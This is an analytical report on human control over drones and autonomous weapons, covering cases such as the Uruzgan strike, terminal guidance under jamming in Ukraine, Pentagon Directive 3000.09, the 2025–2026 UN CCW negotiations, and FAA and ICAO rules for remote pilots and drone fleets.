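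Automation played almost no part in this. People flew the drone, interpreted its video, ordered the attack and fired the weapons. Continuous viewing and full manual control did not lead to sound judgement. The long watch may even have made things worse by giving the crew hours to collect details that fitted their theory.

The role of distance is harder to judge. With the camera's view from above, the crew could not reliably tell a rifle from a tool or a teenager from a man. But the helicopter pilots who fired were close by, and they did not recognise the passengers as civilians until after the first missiles had struck. The captain was in the same province. None of them had anyone who knew the road and the people on it, and a crew in Kandahar could have lacked that too.

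### More time and more reviewers

Defenders of remote crews argue that they are in a better position to judge than a pilot overhead. The pilot may be alone, low on fuel and under fire, while a drone crew can wait and consult a lawyer or an analyst, risking only the aircraft.

The Uruzgan record supports the point about fuel. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* reports that at 5:31 a.m. the AC-130's commander warned that he could stay only about five more minutes unless he had a target to fire on. His crew had to shoot soon or leave, while the Predator stayed.

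Fear for their own lives can also lead pilots to fire too soon. In April 2002 an American F-16 pilot over Afghanistan saw gunfire below and believed that someone was shooting at him. A controller told him to hold fire, but he soon declared self-defence and dropped a bomb, which killed four Canadian soldiers on a training exercise. A Reaper pilot who saw the same flashes on a screen would have had no reason to fear for his life and could have waited for the controller to find out who was there.

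But the available statistics are too poor to settle the matter. Larry Lewis, an analyst who studied classified US military data, found that drone strikes in Afghanistan between mid-2010 and mid-2011 were about ten times as likely per engagement to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. He attributed much of the gap to training. Outsiders cannot check whether the two kinds of aircraft had comparable targets, so the figure isn't proof that distance makes crews careless, but it is evidence against the assumption that remote crews' extra time automatically protects civilians.

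The value of extra reviewers depends on how they are connected. If three people each have an independent, even chance of spotting a mistake, and any of them can stop the attack, all three will miss it one time in eight. If instead one analyst spots the mistake and three people in turn have to pass the warning on, each doing so four times in five, the warning reaches the commander only about half the time (0.8³). Uruzgan was closer to the second arrangement. The analysts in Florida could type "children", but the crew and the controller had to relay the word before it could affect the captain's decision.

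People on a shared link see the same video and hear each other's interpretations, so their judgments are not independent and a tenth viewer may add little. The defenders of remote crews are right that these crews have better opportunities to check. To use those opportunities, commanders need reviewers who can form a view before hearing the crew's and speak directly to whoever gives the order.

### One pilot, several aircraft

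The Air Force was trying to reduce the number of people per aircraft even as crews struggled to interpret a single video feed. In the mid-2000s, it tested a control station that let one pilot fly first two and then four Predators at once over Nevada, DefenceTalk reports. Under the plan, sensor operators would handle simple jobs such as watching a site, and the pilot would take over if a mission called for an airstrike, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expanding Creech UAV Capabilities*.

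In 2009 the Air Force's chief of staff, General Norton Schwartz, still wanted pilots to fly more than one aircraft each, according to SatNews, although the normal arrangement was one Predator, one crew and one ground station. That year the service also published the *USAF Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047*, which was built around increasing automation and a leaner force. But the Air Force did not adopt the early multi-aircraft system, according to the defence publisher Janes.

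The most likely reason is that an uneventful flight can come to need a pilot's full attention. A pilot supervising four drones can take over one for a strike, but someone else then has to look after the other three. If each aircraft needs full attention 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need it at once about 5% of the time. If each needs it 25% of the time, the figure is 26%. Real emergencies also cluster, because bad weather or a firefight can affect several aircraft together. A commander must then keep spare pilots ready, which uses up much of the saving. *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control* (McGrogan and Schneider, 2011) is a thesis by two Air Force officers on this workload problem for the Predator. Experiments on how many machines one person can supervise have since examined the problem in detail.

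The idea returned in a more modest form in August 2019, when General Atomics demonstrated a system that lets one pilot control several Reapers, but only in transit and on routine surveillance, according to Janes. *AFSOC Flies 3 Reapers With One Crew In Shift Towards Near-Peer Conflict* (Roza, 2024) reports that a pilot and a sensor operator in New Mexico controlled three Reapers in December 2023. Their unit belongs to Air Force Special Operations Command, which plans to have single crews control several types of drone, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

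### Uncrewed wingmen in 2026

The Air Force's most ambitious version is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet that flies alongside a fighter. The fighter's pilot gives it orders but doesn't steer it. In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot controlled one of these jets, Anduril's YFQ-44A, in flight for the first time (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The pilot acted as a "quarterback" and gave only high-level directives (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). A year earlier, another F-22 pilot had used a tablet in the cockpit to direct an older drone (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *F-22 Pilot Controls 'CCA Surrogate' Drone from Cockpit*).

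The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme is past the experimental stage. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered two designs into production, one from Anduril and one from General Atomics. It gave a target of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually (*Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*). By September it wanted at least 500 by 2032, according to *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026). The Air Force is buying the aircraft separately from the software that flies their missions, and expects to choose a main software supplier by summer 2027. Both designs have fired a missile, most recently the General Atomics jet, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026).

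In *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the Air Force promises that a human will make every decision to release a weapon and will keep command of the aircraft "at all times". The announcement also quotes a general who said that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". These statements are compatible if the pilot picks out one enemy aircraft and approves one shot. They are much harder to reconcile if the parameters are an area and a type of target, because the pilot might then approve an attack before anybody has seen what the missile will hit. The announcement doesn't specify how narrow the parameters must be.

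The Air Force has not settled how many drones one pilot will direct. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports proposals ranging from three to eight. In December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, warned at a conference that the data could overwhelm pilots. He wants software to combine the output of every sensor and give the person who makes lethal decisions a simple, intuitive choice.

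Some simplification is unavoidable because an F-22 pilot is alone and busy flying. But the captain at Khod also received a simple account of a complicated scene, and that was part of the problem. A display that shows "hostile" without the reasons for doubt would put the pilot in the captain's position, with less time. The arrangement also gives up much of what defenders of remote crews value, since a fighter pilot is in personal danger, short of fuel and time, and has few people to consult.

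### When the link fails

Predators and Reapers flew mostly over countries whose armed forces could neither shoot them down nor seriously disrupt their links. The Air Force knew that this would not last, and its 2013 plan, *RPA Vector*, called for a next generation of remotely piloted aircraft that could operate in contested airspace.

A jammer transmits noise on the frequency that a drone's receiver uses. Radio power falls with the square of distance, so the closer transmitter has an advantage. If a drone is 10 kilometres from its operator and 500 metres from a jammer of equal power, the noise arrives 400 times as strong as the command (10,000 ÷ 500, squared). Directional antennas and frequency changes help, but commands become less likely to get through as the drone approaches a defended target. Small drones also drop behind trees and buildings as they dive, which can cut the link even without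 a jammer.

A large drone that loses its link usually flies a programmed route until the link returns, much as civil rules require of other uncrewed aircraft, but the link doesn't always return. In September 2009 a US fighter shot down an American Reaper over Afghanistan because the Reaper's crew had lost control of it and it was heading for the border. A small attack drone that loses its link a few hundred metres from a tank can rarely circle and wait, so its designers must choose between losing the drone and letting it finish the attack on its own.

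In Ukraine, where both sides jam heavily, designers increasingly build drones that can continue an attack without a link, usually through automated terminal guidance. An operator flies the drone by video, finds a target and marks it on the screen. Software then tracks that patch of the image and steers the drone towards it, even if the link is lost. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation of this sort raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At those rates, an army needs five to ten drones per hit without the software and fewer than two with it. These figures are wartime estimates, not results from a controlled trial, but commanders would have a strong reason to use the software even if the improvement were half as large.

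In July 2025 the drone software company Auterion said it would deliver 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine by the end of the year. Ukraine had used a related technique over much greater distances in its attack on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025. Operators flew the drones remotely, and Ukraine's security service said some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along planned routes.

With terminal guidance, a person still chooses the target. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 18 seconds to cover its last 500 metres, and if the link is down, nobody can call off the attack in that time. The operator is then like a soldier who has fired a homing missile. The guidance software may switch from the marked truck to a similar one beside it, or a civilian may walk up after the operator has lost the video feed.

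Jamming also creates pressure to automate the choice of target. If the link fails before the operator has found a target, terminal guidance is no help, and the mission can continue only if software searches for something to attack. The operator has then chosen an area and a category of target, and the software selects the specific target. Going from following a marked truck to searching for trucks is a fairly small technical step, but it removes the human judgement about that particular truck. Lawyers and diplomats disagree about whether such an attack can be lawful, and under what limits.

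The Russian and Ukrainian armies both fly drones that send video and receive commands through a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind them, which radio jammers cannot affect. The operator can therefore see the target and abort until the moment of impact. The fibre adds weight, snags on obstacles and limits the drone's range, often to 10 or 20 kilometres, so it suits a front line much better than a long-range strike or a fighter's wingman.

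The Air Force has promised human command of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft "at all times". Taken literally, this means that a jet cut off from its pilot must hold its fire, so an enemy could stop it from firing by jamming the link. If the Air Force instead lets the jet complete an attack that the pilot has already approved, human control will depend on how specific that approval was and how long ago the pilot gave it.

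## How weapons rules define human control

A fighter pilot can approve an attack on three particular enemy aircraft, or on any aircraft of a certain type that enters a certain area. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, classifies these two arrangements differently but allows both. It replaced a version from 2012. Diplomats in Geneva have spent 12 years looking for an international standard, and the text they agreed on in September 2026 calls for less control than their draft from nine months earlier.

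### Directive 3000.09

The directive calls a weapon *semi-autonomous* if its users intend it to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An *autonomous* weapon can select and attack targets by itself once someone has activated it. An autonomous weapon is *operator-supervised* if an operator can stop its attacks "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Just Security roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human "in the loop" and operator-supervised ones with a human "on the loop".

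A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. A drone that loses its link and keeps following the truck its operator marked would therefore be semi-autonomous, while a drone that searches an area for trucks would be autonomous. The classification depends on how the weapon is meant to be used as well as what it can do. For example, a homing missile that locks on after launch is still semi-autonomous if the crew follows procedures that make it likely that the seeker will find only the chosen targets when it switches on. The crew has to know what else is nearby, because the missile may not be able to distinguish the chosen targets from other objects.

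The central requirement for both classes is that designers leave room for commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The glossary defines "failure", "target selection" and "operating state", but not "appropriate". The judgment can come from a commander instead of the person at the controls, and it concerns the use of force in general, so a decision to switch on a weapon in a certain area for an hour may satisfy the requirement.

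Requiring a person to approve each attack would contradict the rest of the Pentagon's directive, which defines autonomous weapons as ones that attack without such approval and sets out how officials can authorise them. When the directive came out, an official stressed that it prohibits no particular weapon system, according to Breaking Defense. Requiring approval could also be impractical, since a ship under attack by twenty missiles may not have time for twenty approvals. A person can also approve an attack without exercising much judgment, as the Patriot shootdowns suggest.

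The directive relies mostly on work done before anyone uses the weapon, rather than on approval for each attack. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. A weapon that has lost its link can't get that input, so it would have to break off. Displays must clearly show trained operators what they have to do and what the system will do, and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The relevant personnel must also be able to understand and audit the technology and its data.

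Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and check after software changes that its safety features still work. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained and keep reviewing whether operators and commanders understand the weapon's limits, knowledge that the Patriot crews of 2003 lacked.

The directive calls for the services to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, not to eliminate them. It lists human error, jamming and poor interaction between people and machines as possible causes of failure.

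### Who reviews a weapon, and which weapons skip the review

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the weapon both times. The third reviewer is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. The reviewers check how the weapon provides for human judgment, its limits on time and area, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and the test plans or results. The services need new approvals if they later make a substantial change to the algorithms, targets or intended environment.

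The most important exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks. These weapons may target only objects, such as missiles. A Patriot battery guarding a base in automatic mode appears to qualify. The exemption also covers networked defence by weapons located away from the base they protect. Exempt weapons can skip the senior review even though their supervisors have very little time to act and may be some distance away. They still need testing and a legal review, and must meet the human judgment requirement.

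There is a case for this exemption, since missile defence saves lives and usually involves few types of target. But the 2003 shootdowns involved this kind of system, which is a reason to scrutinise it more. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review, but not the human judgment requirement.

The definition of "operator-supervised" requires that the operator be able to stop the weapon before it does "unacceptable" damage. If a distant supervisor needs eight seconds to notice a mistake and get a stop command to the weapon, and the weapon hits its target six seconds after choosing it, the supervisor can prevent the second wrong attack but not the first. The directive does not specify how much damage is unacceptable, so it is unclear whether this weapon still counts as operator-supervised.

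Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping the ambiguities of the 2012 version. It also objected that the directive lets the United States export autonomous weapons under its ordinary procedures, after which it no longer has exclusive control over them. The complaint about ambiguity seems largely right, because an outsider cannot tell from the text which weapons would fail the test. However, the flexible wording does let one policy cover both a ship's defensive gun and a drone over a city, which need different kinds of supervision.

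The 2023 directive still appears to be in force, with no newer version by August 2026, and Congress may turn part of it into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a defence bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill does not explain what that judgment would look like. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its safety tests. These disclosures could do more for human control than the phrase about human judgment, because they would give Congress some evidence of how the weapons and their supervisors perform.

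### The UN draft of December 2025

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with five protocols on specific kinds of weapon. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of governmental experts to formulate "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, but did not settle whether the instrument would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, collected possible wording in a draft that he revised after each round of talks.

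The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. A weapon can meet this description even if a person has set the parameters of its targets. The draft also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over such weapons. The description is consistent with this call for control, because a person who decides what a weapon will look for, where and for how long has some control over it without choosing the specific target.

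To ensure this control, the draft asked states to take several measures:

- Keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations.
- Make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks it can make autonomously.
- Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without a human, for example by learning during the mission.
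- Make it possible to deactivate the weapon in time, or have it destroy or disable itself.
- Keep the weapon inside a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The draft also prohibited using a weapon if its users could not anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as international humanitarian law requires. This law, also called the law of war, requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. The prohibition was categorical, but the draft said only that states "should" take the listed measures.

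The limits in the second measure protect civilians in different ways. Suppose a weapon hunts military trucks over 10 square kilometres for two hours, and three civilian trucks per square kilometre pass through every hour. If the software mistakes 2% of them for military trucks, the expected number of wrong attacks is

**3 × 10 × 2 × 0.02 = 1.2**

Halving the area or the duration halves the expected number of wrong attacks. But the 2% error rate comes from tests, and software can do much worse in conditions its testers did not foresee. If the true rate is 20%, the expected number rises to 12. A limit of two attacks would allow at most two wrong attacks whatever the error rate, so it is the most useful limit when the commander's other assumptions are wrong.

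States can meet the deactivation measure by giving a weapon a link through which it can receive an order to stop or, if it has no link, a timer that switches it off after a set time. The timer works even under jamming, but it can't stop the weapon early if a civilian approaches.

The draft only asks states to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", which is vague even compared with its other measures. Experiments have found that warnings and training often leave much of the bias in place, so a state could run a short course, claim to have complied and change very little. A requirement to measure how often operators catch the system's mistakes would have been easier to enforce.

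### What changed in September 2026

The group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. In a statement on the second day, Human Rights Watch urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). Documents listed by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, show that the chair circulated a revised draft report on 3 September. The group adopted the final report the next day.

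*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news weekly 한겨레21, compares the final report with the June 2026 draft and finds that states removed many of the safeguards. The table shows the main differences from the December draft.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
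| Effects that users cannot anticipate and limit | Use of the weapon prohibited | Clause removed |
| Number of autonomous attacks | One of the limits states should set | Limit removed |
| Changes to mission parameters | Only with human intervention, if significant | Clause removed |
| Weapons that nobody could use lawfully | States to refrain from making or transferring them | Clause removed |
| Modified weapons | Legal review if the change significantly affects targeting | Clause removed |

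The deletions that 한겨레21 lists do not include timely deactivation or the limits on area, duration and type of target. Presenting the report a week later, the chair said that it still contains measures for exercising control and human judgement, and on risk and accountability.

Israel and the United States objected for different reasons to the draft's prohibition on effects that users cannot anticipate and limit. Israel wanted to keep only the word "limit". It argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not require users to foresee a weapon's effects for its use to be lawful. The United States said the clause duplicated another one that already required states to follow the law. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the draft without objections and fully reflected existing obligations.

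The clause required only as much anticipation as the law already did in the circumstances, so Israel's point that nobody can foresee everything on a battlefield, though correct, does not count against it. The American objection that the clause duplicated existing law is legally stronger, since indiscriminate attacks would remain illegal without it. The clause was still useful, because telling designers and commanders that they must be able to anticipate what a weapon will do gives them more to act on than telling them to obey the law. ICRC (2026), a working paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, defended the clause as a way to put the general ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice.

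Between the June and December drafts, states also removed a clause on making weapons predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Russia, India and Israel complained that some of these terms were unclear. A University of Nottingham representative responded with definitions. Traceability, for example, would mean recording, keeping and being able to reconstruct a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Turkey said that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan answered that it was not asking for that.

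The objection that the terms are unclear is weak now that the Nottingham definitions exist, and the Pentagon already requires weapons technology to be explainable to relevant personnel. Without traceability, investigators may not be able to tell whether a wrong attack came from the software, the operator or the communications link, and an operator could take the blame for a fault that nobody can reconstruct.

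The final report's definition of an autonomous weapon is broader in one respect than that in earlier drafts. It describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together", while the drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. The chair considered the meaning unchanged, but EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) disputes this, because in a military network one sensor may find a target, a second may confirm it and a separate weapon may attack it, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the new definition could cover all of these sensors and weapons.

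This matters for distant supervision because an operator may understand the missile but know little about the sensor that found the target. The UN definition also depends on what a weapon can do, while the Pentagon's classes depend partly on how it is meant to be used. A drone that can hunt for trucks but whose operators always mark the target might therefore be a lethal autonomous weapon under the UN definition and a semi-autonomous one under the Pentagon's.

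### "Control and human judgement"

In the original wording, "human judgement and control", the word "human" applies to both nouns, but in the new wording, "control and human judgement", it clearly applies only to judgement. Human Rights Watch had asked states to keep "human" attached to both. Portugal and Pakistan were also among those who wanted to keep the original order, and 한겨레21 reports the concern that the new order leaves room for control without human involvement.

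Pakistan had distinguished *judgement* from *control* a year earlier. It described judgement as answering questions such as whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. It described control as the ability to act on the answers by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its method or target.

The order of the words matters because not everyone reads them in the same way. Much of the control over a weapon is technical, such as software that keeps a drone inside a boundary on behalf of the person who drew it. The new order makes it easier for a state to argue that a human judged the situation beforehand and the machine supplied the control afterwards. This brings the UN text closer to the American standard, which requires room for human judgment and does not mention human control. It also takes the text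 further from what campaigners meant by meaningful human control when they introduced the phrase in 2013.

### Controlling the weapon or its effects

The wording reflected a disagreement about what people must control, and when. The Red Cross argued in September that people must control a weapon's effects, but not necessarily the weapon itself. This fits ordinary practice. A gunner cannot steer an artillery shell after firing it, but can control its effects by choosing where and when to fire. The Uruzgan strike showed that controlling the machine is not enough.

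A weapon's effects depend as much on where it is used as on the weapon itself. A weapon that attacks anything shaped like a warship may be predictable in an empty stretch of ocean but dangerous near a fishing port. The Red Cross position therefore works only if users can anticipate the effects, and states deleted the clauses on that subject. Without them, "control the effects" could come to mean little more than hoping that the first assessment was right.

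Israel argued that people can exercise control through measures taken beforehand, such as limits on where a weapon operates and what it attacks. This is a good argument for short missions. A commander's check that a target area is empty justifies a missile strike within minutes, but it is a poor basis for a drone that waits overnight for a target, because civilians may arrive in the meantime. If they arrive at random, once every ten hours on average, the chance that none has arrived is e^(−0.05), or about 95%, half an hour after the check, but only e^(−1), or about 37%, after ten hours.

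Norway insisted that people must be able to revise their judgements as circumstances change. This addresses the problem of outdated assessments, but people need new information as well as a way to intervene. An operator with a working stop button but no current information about the area has no reason to press it. Taken strictly, Norway's condition would also rule out many ordinary missiles, which nobody can recall after launch. Under a more workable version, users who cannot update their judgement after launch should set a mission short enough for the original judgement to remain reliable.

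The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people directly and allows others to attack only military objectives by nature (ICRC, 2026). A tank is a military objective by nature, whereas a civilian truck becomes a military objective only through its use, such as when soldiers load it with ammunition. A judgement about a tank will usually stay correct for longer than one about a truck or a person, who may surrender or turn out to be a civilian. The restriction would make advance control safer, but it would not protect civilians near the target.

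Singapore objected that a constant ability to intervene is infeasible in air defence. Arithmetic supports the objection. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs five seconds to assess each one, the operator can assess only 12. The other eight will get through unless a weapon fires at them without an operator assessing each one.

But this argument applies to massed attacks, and states should be careful about extending it to other weapons. The crew that shot down the Tornado faced a single track and could have held fire. Even during a massed attack, a supervisor may be able to close off a sector used by friendly aircraft or stop the whole system. The Pentagon's exemption for local defence is a reasonable model because it applies to a narrow class of weapons and still requires that an operator can step in.

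Pakistan distinguished between care, a standard of conduct, and capacity, the ability to act. An operator may be careful but lack independent information and time, or be careless despite having hours of video and a direct line to the commander. The distinction shows whom a rule should address. Operators can take more care, but they cannot give themselves a better sensor or a faster link, so a rule that requires only care can leave them responsible for failures that designers and commanders made likely.

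Bangladesh warned that human involvement must not become merely remote or procedural. The warning about procedure is well founded, and armies could test for the problem by slipping wrong targets into exercises and counting how often operators reject them. If operators approve nearly all of the wrong targets, their approval is little more than a formality.

"Remote" is a less useful standard. If it refers to physical distance, it would count against well-informed crews in another country as well as badly informed ones, and it would not apply to the Patriot crews. If it refers to a decision made long before the attack, the objection is much the same as Norway's, and a limit on the mission's duration would address it more precisely.

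### The Review Conference

The expert group could only make recommendations, so it asked the convention's five-yearly Review Conference to endorse its text and decide how the work should continue. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records, in a machine-made transcript, the positions states had already set out at a preparatory meeting in September. Austria was disappointed that a few delegations had forced through fundamental changes at the last minute, but wanted to use the agreed text as the basis for treaty negotiations. It warned that different national interpretations could undermine the law. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepted that human control is important, but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods.

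Russia's approach would let states adapt control to very different weapons, but it would make the obligation almost impossible to enforce. A state that approves each attack and a state that approves a whole region for a week could both claim to have chosen a suitable form of control.

The conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a majority began the week in favour of negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. Løvold supports a treaty and is critical of both countries, but his account of the successive drafts is specific. By Thursday, the text included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, delegates were considering a proposal to negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions.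 Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by 3:30 a.m.

States finally agreed on 21 November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The mandate leaves the legal status of this weapons instrument open, and the consensus rule lets any member later refuse to make it binding. The word "elaborate" does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted a binding convention five years later, though that committee knew from the beginning that it was writing a convention.

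Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, as states did with the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. They could agree on stricter rules without Russian or American consent, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined it. The law of war still applies to every autonomous weapon, and governments decide for themselves how much supervision that law requires. US commanders are bound by Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels" of human judgment but does not define them.

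## How aviation rules treat remote pilots and drone fleets

Weapons rules mostly leave open who must exercise judgment over an attack. Civil aviation rules have long been more specific, because every flight has a pilot in command. US law makes that pilot "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and the "final authority" on it, and lets the pilot depart from the flying rules as far as an emergency requires. One person therefore has the information, the controls and the responsibility. Regulators kept this arrangement when pilots began flying aircraft from the ground, but the United States has proposed abandoning it for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight.

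### The pilot in command on the ground

The 1944 Chicago Convention prohibits flying a pilotless aircraft over another country without that country's special permission. The treaty also created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now the UN agency for aviation standards, which treats an aircraft with a distant pilot as an ordinary aircraft whose cockpit is elsewhere. The operator designates a *remote pilot in command*, who is in charge of the safe conduct of the flight, as a pilot on board would be. ICAO's 2015 manual on these aircraft did not cover autonomous aircraft or control stations that manage several aircraft at once, so its model was one pilot in command of one aircraft.

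A package of ICAO standards based on this model became applicable on 26 November 2026. It covers international flights by remotely piloted aircraft, as well as the aircraft's airworthiness and control links. ICAO's standards for remote pilot licences had applied since 2022. The package is meant for large certified aircraft, such as a cargo drone that shares airways with airliners, while a drone delivering food in Texas remains under national rules.

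For a remote pilot, the radio link is part of the flight controls, so ICAO specifies its performance with four quantities:

- *Transaction time* is the longest time that an exchange between pilot and aircraft may take.
- *Continuity* is the probability that an exchange, once started, finishes within that time.
- *Availability* is the probability that the pilot can start an exchange when needed.
- *Integrity* is the probability that an exchange contains no undetected error.

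These quantities are more useful for safety than a median delay, which doesn't measure how late the slowest messages are. A fleet operator has to treat lost links as routine, even if they are rare for each aircraft. With 99.9% availability, one aircraft is without its link for an average of 3.6 seconds per hour. If 100 such aircraft are flying and their outages are independent, the chance that at least one is without its link at any given moment is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or nearly 10%.

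An aircraft that loses its link should therefore behave in a way others can predict. Before take-off, the operator programs a route for this. The aircraft might continue to a set point, circle there in case the link returns, and then fly to a chosen landing site. Its transponder, the device that identifies it to air traffic control, sends the code 7400, which means "lost link". The remote pilot telephones the controllers to explain what the aircraft will do, and they keep other traffic away from it. The pilot's control then consists of decisions made before the flight, which may no longer suit the weather or traffic.

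Long flights can also require a handover between control stations, and a handover can go wrong even between two consoles in the same room. On 25 April 2006, a US Customs and Border Protection Predator B patrolling the Mexican border crashed near Nogales, Arizona, without injuring anyone. The pilot's console had locked up, so the pilot switched control to the next console, which a colleague had been using to operate the camera. After the switch, a lever that had adjusted the camera controlled the engine's fuel. It was in the position that cut off the fuel, so the engine stopped. The NTSB found that the pilot had not followed the checklist for matching the controls before switching.

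### Part 107 and its exceptions

In the United States, most commercial pilots of small drones fly under Part 107, a 2016 Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulation. They have to pass a knowledge test and normally have to keep the drone in sight. Section 107.35, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*, prohibits anyone from handling the controls, or acting as remote pilot in command or visual observer, for more than one drone at the same time.

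The FAA can waive this limit for an applicant who shows that the operation will be safe. In the most extreme case, light shows, a single pilot commands hundreds of drones. Software flies them in a choreographed pattern inside a closed area, and the pilot mainly decides whether to launch and whether to abort. In December 2024, drones at a holiday show in Orlando, Florida, collided and fell, seriously injuring a seven-year-old boy. The NTSB's preliminary findings pointed to setup errors that had left the flight paths misaligned with the site. One person can't individually correct hundreds of drones flying the wrong pattern, so the pilot's most important chance to prevent such an accident comes before launch.

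The FAA does not grant Part 107 waivers for paid deliveries beyond the pilot's sight, so delivery firms mostly operate under Part 135, which was written for charter airlines and air taxis. They get exemptions from the requirements that don't suit drones. Matternet, which delivers medical samples and other small packages, has announced FAA approval for one pilot to oversee up to 20 of its drones. Percepto, whose drones inspect industrial sites, has reported a waiver that allows one pilot to oversee 30.

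The number of drones per pilot is hard to compare across operations. In a light show, one pilot supervises hundreds of drones, but they share a small area that the organisers have cleared, and they can all land together. Twenty delivery drones may be over twenty different streets, each with its own weather, obstacles and passing helicopters. The light show may therefore be easier to supervise, despite its higher ratio. Experiments on how many machines one person can supervise are more informative than the approved ratios.

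### A supervisor and coordinators instead of a pilot

On 7 August 2025 the FAA proposed a new regulation, Part 108, to replace the case-by-case approvals for drones flying out of sight. Under the proposal, drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds could fly at or below 400 feet in FAA-approved areas. Congress gave the agency 16 months to issue a final rule, so the deadline is 7 December 2026. The White House office that reviews regulations received the final text on 10 July and was still reviewing it on 3 December, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). The details below come from the 2025 proposal, and the final rule may change them.

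The FAA's proposal has no pilot and would divide the pilot's job between two positions. DroneXL (2025), a drone news site, reports the FAA's reasoning that "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease" as drones become more autonomous, and that certifying pilots would not suit the flights the agency has in mind.

| | Remote pilot in command (Part 107) | Flight coordinator (Part 108) | Operations supervisor (Part 108) |
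|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Flies the drone or directs its flight | Oversees flights and intervenes if necessary | Answers for the safety of the whole operation |
| Qualification | FAA certificate, after a knowledge test | Company training and five hours' experience with the model; no FAA certificate | Training, experience or expertise, as judged by the company; no FAA certificate |
| Number of drones | One, unless the FAA waives the limit | No fixed number | All of them |

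The FAA calls the supervisor "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" the safety and security of the company's flights. This is almost exactly the traditional wording for a pilot in command, but it now applies to a manager who need not be watching any of the aircraft. The coordinator watches the aircraft but has less power than a pilot.

The FAA would deliberately limit the coordinator's control. It would prohibit designs that rely on manual control through a stick, pedals or a throttle, and would allow buttons and touchscreens only for "simple commands such as changes in air speed, altitude, and heading". This is sensible for a drone on a delayed link, since delay makes hand-flying difficult, as Predator crews found when landing by satellite. But a coordinator limited to simple commands can do little about a drone that no longer follows them properly, so the automation must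 handle most faults by itself.

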